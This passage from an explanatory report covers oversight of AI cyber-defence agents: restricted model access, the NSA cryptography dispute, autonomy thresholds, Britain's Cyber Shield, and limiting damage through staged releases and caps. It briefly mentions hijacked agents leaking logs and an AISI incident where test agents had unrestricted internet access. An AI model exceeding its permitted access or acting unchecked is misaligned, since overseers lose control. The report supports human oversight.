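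A six-month lead is long enough to install thousands of ready-made patches. But at the average pace in VulnCheck's count, about 31 fixes a month, fewer than 200 of the flaws Anthropic has reported would be repaired in that time. A head start can therefore help a well-staffed company a great deal, but it can do little for a volunteer project unless the project also gets money or people. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and later announced a $35 million fund for open-source projects.

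### Leaks, unequal access and dependence

Each new user of a less restricted model is another possible leak. If every approved organisation had a 1 per cent chance each year of having a login stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. A stolen login is less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can cancel the login once somebody notices the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues for monitoring partly because stolen logins are hard to detect without watching for unusual activity. A buyer that wants both privacy and a less restricted model therefore has to do some of the monitoring itself.

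Restricted access also favours organisations that the developer already knows. The first partners were mostly very large organisations with big security teams. A small hospital could not apply until later, and even now it may have nobody to run the model. If the hospital's suppliers have access, it can still benefit from their patches. Unequal access therefore matters less for software from suppliers than for programs that an organisation wrote itself, which no supplier will check.

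Early on, outsiders could also do little to check Anthropic's claims. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Bloomberg that it was hard to judge the significance of Mythos without more hands-on testing. The wider programme makes checking easier, and buyers can compare Mythos with a cheaper model on their own code before relying on it.

Dependence on a few firms is harder to avoid. Tuncdogan lists vendor policy, prices, safety rules and export controls among the things that could cut off access. An organisation with an in-house substitute can keep working, but only as well as the substitute performs. It should therefore test the substitute too, to find out which parts of the job the substitute can't do.

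### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Defender-first access works best when defenders can fix a flaw soon after learning about it. But a flaw in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can take years to fix because everyone who relies on the flawed method has to replace it. An attacker may also have stored encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and no patch can protect those copies.

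Anthropic published some earlier discoveries. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI could hardly have become good at this at a better time. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, and researchers could test the new methods before everyone depended on them.

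In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies had told the US government, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

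By then, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all the laboratories had complied. He writes that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

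On 8 December, the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

One advantage of a pause is that rivals can't steal results that haven't been produced. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. Even a hint that a weakness exists could show a rival where to look. If replacing the old encryption methods takes years, a few months without new discoveries could be worthwhile.

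Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts that secrecy is needed but not that research should slow down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect their systems. But she argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

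The joint statement partly supports her view. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could plausibly do the same, whether or not the first two stopped. But the companies did not reveal whether they had found the same weaknesses, and both are among the world's best-equipped laboratories. A pause could therefore still gain some time, and it would leave less material to steal, but defenders would learn less about which methods to replace first. Since the new standards already exist and do not share the weaknesses, carefully keeping methods secret and changing over faster seems better than a general halt. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

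An organisation can follow them without a powerful defender. It has to find out where it uses the old methods, ask its suppliers for replacements and install them. In the meantime, AI for testing cryptography may become harder to access. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, describes possible rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial users may do. A security team that relies on a rented model to examine its own encryption should therefore be ready to lose access for this work, even if it has passed the developer's vetting.

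## Deciding what the defender may do without asking

After picking a model, a company still has to decide which actions the model may take before a person reviews them. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises interim guidance from August 2026 in which the NCSC advises organisations to decide this before choosing any technical controls. An agent that acts more freely can do more damage if it makes a mistake or is hijacked, so the other controls have to be stronger.

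### From advice to unsupervised action

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It adapts the idea from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
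|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Nothing | Reads raw logs, blocks addresses and isolates machines by hand |
| 1: assisted | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Makes every decision |
| 2: semi-autonomous | Handles routine detection and prepares a response | Approves or rejects critical actions |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines | Reviews the work periodically and handles cases that the AI flags as uncertain or new |
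| 4: fully autonomous | Hunts for intruders, contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models | Audits decisions and sets policy |

At level 3, a serious mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. Level 4 has the same risk, and if the AI updates its own detection models, the company is soon running a different defender from the one it tested.

The terms for the person's role are less settled. In Heaton's summary, a "human on the loop" approves each step, while Mohsin and colleagues use the phrase for someone who watches and steps in when necessary. A company's policy should therefore state what the person does.

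Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, makes a different distinction, between automation and autonomy. An automated system follows steps set in advance. He calls a system autonomous only if it can adapt to situations its designers didn't program it for. This is separate from whether the system needs approval before it acts. A fixed rule that isolates any laptop contacting hundreds of others acts without approval, but it is only automation in his sense. An AI agent that plans its own investigation adapts well, even if it has to wait for an analyst before acting.

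How far a company can trust a defender to act without asking depends on how predictable the defender is and how well it handles unforeseen cases. People can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do, but the rule fails in cases that nobody foresaw, and attackers look for those cases. An adaptive agent may handle them, but it may also choose an action that nobody expected, so the company needs to list the actions the agent is allowed to take without asking.

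Mayoral-Vilches worries that buyers of a tool labelled "autonomous" will withdraw their staff just when the tool faces a situation outside its rules. His example is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its reports before sending them. On his scale, which runs from 0 (no tools at all) to 5 (no human help under any conditions), the best systems of 2025 reached level 3 or 4. He put a system from his own company, Alias Robotics, at level 4. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example is still a good reason to find out who checks a product's output before believing the label.

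### Why one level is too coarse

Neither level 1 nor level 4 suits a company's whole defender. At level 1, an analyst has to carry out even the simplest block by hand, while at level 4 the defender can stop the payroll server without asking.

Mohsin and colleagues set autonomy by task instead, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assign 0.8 to 1.0 to blocking a known malicious address, 0.4 to 0.7 to sorting phishing emails, and 0.1 to 0.3 to investigating an attack through an unknown flaw. This is an improvement, but a single task can include actions with very different consequences. Investigating that attack involves reading logs, which changes nothing, but it might end in shutting down a server, which could stop the business. The company can let the defender read every relevant log without asking and still require it to ask before shutting down the server.

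They also offer a formula for the right amount of autonomy:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*<sub>1</sub>*C* + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*R*)(1 − *T*).

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1, and the two *λ*s are weights. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, its past performance and how uncertain it is. For a simple but risky task (*C* = 0.2, *R* = 0.8) with moderate trust (*T* = 0.5) and both weights at 0.5, *A* is 0.75, which corresponds to level 3.

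The formula captures the idea that people should delegate less when a task is hard or risky, and more when the AI has earned their trust. But it works badly as a rule for setting permissions. If trust is complete, *A* is 1 however great the risk. The formula also leaves out the harm that waiting can cause, so it gives the same result whether the attacker needs ten seconds or ten days to do serious damage.

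### When acting at once is worth the risk

A better rule compares the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake. Suppose the defender has raised an alert and can either act now or wait for an analyst who will make the right decision. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real. If it is real, acting now avoids the loss *L* that would build up during the wait. If it is false, acting now costs *W*, the cost of a wrongful action, which the analyst would have prevented. Acting now is better on average when

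*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*,

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*).

For example, if a laptop is infected, waiting could cost $20,000 as the infection spreads, while isolating a healthy laptop costs about $200 in lost work. The defender should isolate a laptop if *p*, the probability that it is infected, is above 200/20,200, or about 1 per cent. It could isolate 100 healthy laptops for every infected one and break even.

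For a hospital server that holds patient records, waiting could cost $500,000 if there is an intruder, but stopping the server by mistake would also cost $500,000. The threshold for stopping it is therefore a 50 per cent chance of an intruder, so the defender needs far stronger evidence here.

*L* is only the loss caused by the wait, not the whole cost of an intrusion. In the laptop example, waiting might cost only $300 if an analyst is on duty and answers within two minutes, which would raise the threshold to 40 per cent. The company could reasonably let the defender isolate laptops without asking at night but require it to ask during the day.

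The table applies the rule to five actions. The dollar figures are illustrative, and each company would have to estimate its own.

| Action | Loss from waiting (*L*) | Cost of a wrongful action (*W*) | Threshold for *p* | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Varies | Almost nothing | Near 0% | Never ask |
| Block an outside address for an hour | $2,000 | $100 | 5% | Act, then report |
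| Isolate a laptop | $20,000 | $200 | 1% | Act, then report |
| Disable an administrator's account | $150,000 | $50,000 | 25% | Ask, unless the evidence is strong and nobody is on duty |
| Stop the hospital server | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% | Ask |

Mistakenly blocking an address does less harm than mistakenly isolating a laptop, but blocking has the higher threshold because waiting to do it also does less harm. Disabling an administrator's account is a difficult decision because a thief using it can do enormous damage, but the real administrator may be the person trying to stop the attack. Reading logs also carries some risk, since a hijacked agent could leak what it reads. The company should limit which logs the agent's account can open, because asking an analyst to approve each search would do little to prevent leaks.

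In the table, the defender must ask before acting on the hospital server even if it reports a *p* above 50 per cent, because its estimate may be wrong. If it reports 60 per cent and the true figure is 40, acting loses $100,000 on average. The same error about a laptop would not change the decision, since 40 per cent is still far above the laptop's threshold of 1 per cent. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to patients when doctors can't see their records.

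Another weakness of the rule is that it treats each mistake as separate. Isolating one healthy laptop costs $200, but isolating all of them at once would cost far more than $200 each. Companies saw this in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

### Why most alarms are false

The harder part of the calculation is estimating *p*, which is often much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, such as logins and network connections, and ten of them belong to real attacks. The detector flags 99 per cent of the attack events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten real alerts and 1,000 false alarms a day, so an alert has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

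In general, if *r* is the share of events that are real attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events on which it raises an alarm,

*p* = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, even a tiny *f* produces more false alarms than there are attacks to catch.

This detector is almost exactly at the threshold for the laptops. If every alert led to an isolation, the company would save about $198,000 a day by stopping real infections and lose about $200,000 to false alarms. A company with 5,000 laptops would also isolate a fifth of them every day, and its help desk could not reconnect them for $200 each at that volume. The detector falls far short of the threshold for the hospital server.

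Figures from real security teams are rough but support the same conclusion. Mohsin and colleagues cite studies in which up to 80, 90 or 99 per cent of alerts were false. Taken at face value, those figures put *p* between 1 and 20 per cent. Such values could be enough to justify isolating a laptop on an alert alone, but not disabling an administrator's account or stopping the server.

### When a better detector earns more autonomy

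Whether a more capable detector should have more autonomy depends on what it does better.

| Detector | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches every attack | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Raises a hundredth as many false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Catching every attack makes a detector better at its job, but it doesn't justify giving the detector more freedom to act on its alerts. By contrast, cutting false alarms to a tenth makes isolating laptops clearly worthwhile, though even a hundredfold cut only brings the detector to the break-even point for the hospital server. If the company bought a new model because it was better at finding software flaws, that skill alone would be no reason to let it act on anything without asking.

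A capable model can also raise *p* by investigating an alert before it acts. It might check whether the suspicious login came from the employee's usual city, or whether the IT department had planned the odd network traffic. Suppose this check confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of false alarms. Of the detector's 1,010 alerts, about nine real ones and 20 false ones remain, and *p* rises from 1 to 32 per cent. That is above the threshold for disabling an administrator's account but below the one for the server. The gain is smaller if whatever fooled the detector also fools the model, and smaller again if the attacker does serious damage while the model is checking.

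Circumstances can change *p* as much as a better model can. During a known attack, perhaps 1,000 of the day's million events are real instead of ten. The original detector's alerts are then about 50 per cent likely to be real, and the company has good reason to let the detector do more without asking until the attack is over. But an attacker could exploit this policy by staging an obvious attack in one place so that the defender starts disconnecting machines everywhere else.

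A company can measure *p* on its own network before giving the defender any power. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that a new malware detector might start by only monitoring, and take an active role once people have confirmed its accuracy. The company can record what the detector would have done each day and have analysts check a sample. It can find false alarms on days without attacks, but it needs to stage intrusions to learn how many attacks the detector misses.

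### What organisations do now

Surveys suggest that most security teams keep a person in charge, though none of the surveys is fully independent. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) is probably the closest to independent, although SANS trains security staff and the survey had commercial sponsors. Of its 444 respondents' security operations centres, 79 per cent used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow. Many of the rest have probably never written down what their AI may do without asking.

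A second SANS survey covers action more directly. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that 39 per cent of respondents had adopted automated incident response and 37 per cent said they trusted AI. Swimlane sells security automation, and Matt Bromiley, who wrote the survey report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), works at Prophet Security, a security company. "Automated" could also cover fixed rules and actions that wait for approval, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how many teams let AI act alone.

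In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14 per cent of security professionals said that AI in their operations centre could act independently, 70 per cent said that it needed human approval and 13 per cent said that it only made recommendations. Darktrace sells AI that responds to attacks, so it benefits if buyers see such tools as normal, although its figure for independent action is low.

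The answers also varied by job, with 18 per cent of chief information security officers saying their AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of the analysts who deal with threats. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their tools are, but the two groups may also have worked for different kinds of organisation. Either way, an executive who wants to know what the defender can do should check its permissions.

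Darktrace asked for a single level of autonomy for the whole operations centre, so the 14 per cent may include teams whose AI can block an address but needs approval for everything else. The reasons for limiting autonomy are also unclear. Seventy-four per cent said they were limiting it until AI could explain its reasoning better, yet 89 per cent said they already had good visibility into that reasoning.

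### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to go much further with Cyber Shield, a planned system of "red" and "blue" agents that would cover government networks and critical services. The NCSC is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published an outline on 7 July 2026. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that the networks' owners would keep control of the agents.

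The plan has six parts:

- agents reliable enough to make significant changes to live systems, and able to explain them
- secure cooperation between agents that belong to different organisations
- automated discovery and repair of flaws
- sharing of what one organisation's agents learn with the others
- automated scans of important British internet addresses
- rapid countermeasures across the whole country, such as blocking a malicious website for everyone.

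The scans already exist in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. According to Conventus Law, the agents would identify threats first and move towards automated repair later, so the government also plans to extend autonomy in stages.

The system has no firm launch date. In May, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said it would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The July outline had no timeline, and the NCSC admitted that parts of the plan need significant research progress. Martin reported in September that the agency would soon publish a research agenda on the open problems.

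Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports reactions from the security industry. A director at the security company Illumio said that many essential services run on old systems with slow patching schedules, so their defences would not work at machine speed however capable the agents were. He also doubted that public bodies could sustain the cost. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the agents' findings. This is a serious doubt, because few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects have been marked as fixed. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration tests at CybaVerse, said that attackers often get in through weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than the sort of technical flaw an AI agent would flag.

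These critics work for companies that sell security products or services, and some of their advice would bring those companies business. But their main points match the NCSC's own warnings about delivery and basic security.

Nationwide blocking also shows that the threshold does not account for the scale of a mistake. Suppose that wrongly blocking a website costs one company $100 and waiting to block a malicious one costs it $2,000. If 10,000 companies share the same automatic block, both figures rise 10,000-fold and the threshold stays at 5 per cent, but a single mistake now costs $1 million and affects every company at once. A government may reasonably demand stronger evidence for such a block than the formula requires.

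### Machine speed or human approval

The NCSC says defenders need speed because AI has cut some of an attacker's work, such as scouting a network and finding flaws, from weeks to minutes. But *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet detected any attacks by fully autonomous AI when it announced Cyber Shield.

How soon an attacker can do serious damage also matters more than how fast it works. AISI's simulated attacks took hours, so waiting ten minutes for approval would have made little difference if a detector had noticed the attacker early. The same wait could be disastrous against ransomware that is already spreading between laptops. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason to let the AI isolate infected machines without asking, but a much weaker reason to let it choose and install a patch, which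 may break the service it is meant to protect.

Human approval is useful mostly because the person knows things the AI does not. An analyst may know that a strange midnight login belongs to a contractor moving a database, or that surgeons are using the server tonight. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, describes an AISI report on an incident in which the agents under test had unrestricted internet access. AISI identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage.

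Chismon stresses accountability, which is another reason to keep people involved, but a person can also be accountable for a rule. If a named manager decides in advance that the defender may isolate laptops at night, that manager is responsible when it isolates the wrong one. This works for narrow, repeated actions whose consequences the manager can predict, but poorly for stopping the hospital server, where the right decision depends on what is happening that night.

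Approval also takes time that security teams may not have. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. At ten minutes each, 3,000 alerts would keep more than 60 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. A team of six would have less than a minute for each alert in the same shift.

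Under that pressure, approval can become a formality. Mohsin and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough thought. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary of the SANS survey of security operations centres, describes confident, well-formatted AI output that "go[es] unchallenged". Elastic sells security software, and it is interpreting a survey, not counting how often analysts approve mistakes. The danger is plausible, but it is unclear how common it is.

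The threshold formula shows what a company loses when this happens. It assumed that the analyst always stops a wrongful action. Suppose instead that the analyst wrongly approves a share *a* of false alarms. Waiting then prevents only (1 − *a*) of the wrongful actions, and the threshold falls to

(1 − *a*)*W* / (*L* + (1 − *a*)*W*).

If the analyst approves nine in ten false alarms, the threshold for stopping the hospital server without asking drops from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. It drops because asking would prevent few wrongful shutdowns while still giving real intruders more time, not because stopping the server without asking has become safer. If the analyst approves everything, asking delays the response and prevents no wrongful shutdowns.

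The company can often make approval work again by requiring it for fewer actions, and removing the analyst instead would be a mistake. If the defender handles blocked addresses and night-time laptops without asking, the analysts may have only a few requests a day and enough time to judge them properly. They also need to see the evidence behind each request, including any that counts against it, because a recommendation alone gives them little basis for disagreeing.

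Sometimes a milder action can replace the one that needs approval. The hospital might let the defender cut the server's connection to the internet while keeping it available to the wards. If that prevents $400,000 of the loss that waiting would cause, and a mistaken disconnection costs $20,000, the threshold is about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for stopping the server. An analyst then has more time to decide whether to shut it down completely.

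A company can test its approval step by occasionally adding a request that the analysts ought to refuse, such as one to disable the account of an administrator who is doing scheduled maintenance. It sets the system so that approving the request has no effect. If the analysts approve eight out of ten such requests, the company should not count on them to catch the defender's real mistakes.

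## Limiting the damage a defender can do by mistake

Analysts will sometimes approve a harmful action, and a defender is allowed to take some actions without anyone reviewing them first. An organisation therefore also has to limit how much damage a single mistake can do. Three accidents from before the current generation of AI agents show that this is necessary even if the defender is a very simple program.

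### Welchia, 2003

In August 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Blaster was spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had announced the month before. About a week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), that used the same flaw. Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, explains that Welchia shut Blaster down, deleted it and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It then searched for more computers to enter.

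Welchia did most of its damage by searching for other computers. Each infected machine sent pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, to blocks of 65,536 addresses at a time. If 1,000 infected machines each worked through one block, they would send more than 65 million pings. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) blames a faulty high-speed scanner and describes Welchia as far more disruptive to networks than Blaster, which searched slowly.

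Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 US Navy computers nearly stopped. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia, the supposed cure for Blaster, did harm on that network that Blaster had not. Rowe (2003) told a mailing list that Welchia's pings had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University in Michigan. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that the US State Department cut the connection between Washington and its embassies while it assessed the damage. For nine hours, embassies could not run background checks on visa applicants.

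Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis point out that the worm also left a backdoor on each machine, and they think it installed the patch mainly to keep rivals out. But the flood of pings would have been the same even if the author had only wanted to help.

### BrickerBot and Hajime, 2016–2017

In late 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over insecure devices, such as cameras and home routers, and flood victims with traffic from them. Somebody calling himself the Janit0r responded with BrickerBot, which broke into the same kinds of device. In an interview summarised in Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, he said BrickerBot had 84 routines for securing devices and a "Plan B" of erasing the storage of any device too badly designed to secure. Erasing the storage kept Mirai from using the device but also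 made it unusable for its owner.

Nobody knows how many devices BrickerBot disabled. The Janit0r claimed two million in that interview, while F5's *BrickerBot* says he claimed ten million. Radware's *BrickerBot.3* reports 1,895 attacks recorded on the security company's decoy devices in four days, which confirms that the campaign was real but doesn't show how much it destroyed.

In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider, lost their connections when their modems stopped working. The company took nearly two weeks to repair them all, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*. The Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network but other malware had infected the modems at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the damage BrickerBot caused.

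Hajime, a gentler worm from the same period, closed some of the openings that Mirai used and left devices working, but the protection disappeared whenever a device restarted.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and sends it new detection rules several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of these rules made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call systems failed.

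CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The rule required the sensor to check a list of 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer instead of one program.

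The mismatch had been there since February. The 21st entry was a wildcard, which accepts anything, in every test and in the four earlier rules of this type, so the sensor had never needed the missing value. The program that checked new rules missed the problem because it was also written as if there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were off during that time were unaffected, but withdrawing the rule did not fix those that had already crashed, and at first somebody had to repair each one by hand. Meyers (2024) says in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July and that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July. That was close to a full recovery, because the number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from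 week to week.

AI did not cause the accident. The faulty rule was a simple pattern to match, separate from the product's AI models. When a congressman asked at a hearing on the outage whether AI had decided to release the rule, Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said no (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

### What made the accidents so large

| | Skill | Permissions | Reach | Reversibility |
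|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | Could enter a machine and patch it, but searched for others badly | None, so it broke in | Any vulnerable machine it could find | Easy on one machine, slow across thousands |
| BrickerBot | Could secure some devices and erase others | None, so it broke in | Any insecure device it could find | Little or none once it had erased a device |
| CrowdStrike's rule | Simple pattern matching | The core of Windows, with the customer's consent | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Repair by hand at first |

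Welchia and the CrowdStrike rule became disasters mainly because they reached so many computers. On a single computer, either would have been a nuisance. CrowdStrike's mistake was worse because its sensor had permission to run in the kernel. A crash outside the kernel would probably have stopped only the sensor. BrickerBot's worst harm came from an action that nobody could undo. In all three cases, the program only had to be able to carry out a harmful action many times.

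A more capable defender may make fewer mistakes, although in the 2026 contest on simulated networks the frontier model cut off every server just as the small model did. Each mistake can also still affect as many machines. The expected damage is roughly

mistakes per year × machines per mistake × cost per machine.

Suppose a company buys a model that makes half as many mistakes and, because it trusts the model more, lets each command reach 1,000 machines instead of 100. The expected damage is five times as high. The damage per machine also depends on how easily staff can reverse a mistake, because restoring a machine in a minute costs much less than replacing it.

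### Releasing a change in stages

A defender can limit the reach of a mistake by trying each change on a few machines first. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of the sensor, but it treated rules as settings, not software, and sent them to every customer at once. It now sends new rules to its own computers first, then to customers who volunteered to get them early, and then to everyone else. Customers can also choose to wait longer or refuse an update.

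Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and its defender writes a rule that crashes every machine that receives it. The company could send the rule to all of them, or send it to 1 per cent first and watch those for 30 minutes. Assume that the company has ten technicians, each of whom needs 15 minutes to repair a machine, and that each crash costs at least $200 in lost work.

| | Sent to all 10,000 | Sent to 100 and watched |
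|---|---|---|
| Machines that crash | 10,000 | 100 |
| Repair work | 2,500 hours | 25 hours |
| Time until the last machine works | About 31 working days | 2.5 hours |
| Lost work | At least $2,000,000 | At least $20,000 |

The trial saves at least $1.98 million. The true saving would be much larger because a computer that stays broken for a month costs far more than $200.

The trial leaves 9,900 machines without the rule for 30 minutes. On an ordinary day this does almost no harm. But suppose the rule is sound and would stop ransomware that has infected ten machines, with the number infected doubling every 15 minutes. By the end of the trial, 40 machines are infected. If each infection costs $5,000, the 30 additional infections cost $150,000.

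The company can compare these two figures in the same way it compared acting at once with asking an analyst. During this attack, the 30-minute trial is worthwhile only if the chance that the rule is faulty is above about 7 per cent. A five-minute trial would cost about $13,000, which lowers the threshold to about 0.7 per cent. A short trial is often better than none, because an untested rule that an AI wrote in the middle of an incident could easily have a higher chance than that of being faulty.

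Some attacks spread too fast for even a five-minute trial. *Week in review* (Musil, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled in size every 8.5 seconds when it first appeared and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. No company could write and send a new rule that quickly, with or without a trial. The protection has to be in place already, which is a reason to test emergency rules long before anyone needs them.

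CrowdStrike's record gives a rough idea of what staging is worth when disasters are rare. Meyers said the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and had gone a decade without an incident of this kind. At that pace, it would release about 40,000 updates in ten years. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion, or about $135,000 per update. If staging had prevented nearly all the loss, it would have been worthwhile as long as the delay to each update cost all customers together less than that on average. One disaster is too few to give a reliable rate, and the rate for AI-written rules may be quite different.

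Delaying a patch can also do harm. When Welchia arrived, the Navy was still testing the patch that would have kept it out, because earlier patches had caused problems. Navy captain Chris Christopher said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you". He wished the Navy had released the patch two days earlier.

How long to watch the trial machines depends on how soon a fault would show. CrowdStrike's rule crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of message, so a short trial would probably have revealed the fault. A rule that blocks the payroll program might look harmless until the end of the month. A crashed computer can't send an error report, so the company should stop the release if the trial machines stop reporting, as well as when they report errors.

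A company should choose its trial group to include every important kind of machine, because a random sample is likely to miss the rare ones. If a rule breaks 3 per cent of the company's computers, a sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if it breaks only the ten payroll servers, the chance is about 10 per cent. Ideally, each server on trial should have a spare to take over from it.

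When the supplier of a rented model replaces it with a new version, the defender's behaviour can change on every machine at once. If the supplier allows it, the company should try the new version on a few machines first and keep the rest on the old one.

### Caps and expiry dates

Staged release suits a change that should eventually reach every machine. It is less useful when the defender makes many separate decisions, such as isolating one laptop after another. In that case, the company can cap the number of actions per hour. If the defender may isolate 20 laptops an hour and nobody notices a fault for eight hours, it can wrongly isolate at most 160, costing $32,000 at $200 each. Without a cap, it might isolate all 5,000 laptops.

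A cap on how many laptops the defender can isolate per hour may be too low for a real outbreak. If ransomware infects 200 laptops at once and the cap is 20 an hour, the defender needs ten hours to isolate them all. An attacker who knows about the cap could also use it up by staging harmless-looking infections elsewhere first. The company can reduce both problems by alerting an analyst when the defender nears the cap and letting the analyst raise it.

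A cap also has to cover all copies of the defender together. If 50 agents may each isolate 20 laptops an hour, together they can isolate 1,000 an hour. One system, such as the management server that carries out the isolations, should therefore keep the count for all of them.

Even an action within the cap can do harm for a long time if everybody forgets about it. Welchia's author programmed the worm to remove itself after a set date. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines by the end of 2003. After 1 January, the remaining copies began to delete themselves as machines restarted, and network traffic returned to normal. This was one network operator's estimate, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies than months of work by administrators.

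A company can also make blocks and isolations expire. An isolation might end after four hours unless the defender or an analyst renews it with fresh evidence. A real intruder could regain access when the time runs out, so a machine with a confirmed infection should stay isolated until somebody has cleaned it. The expiry also has to work if the defender crashes, which it can if the network equipment lifts blocks on its own timer. Expiry does not help with actions that cannot be undone, such as erasing data.

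### Undoing mistakes and stopping the defender

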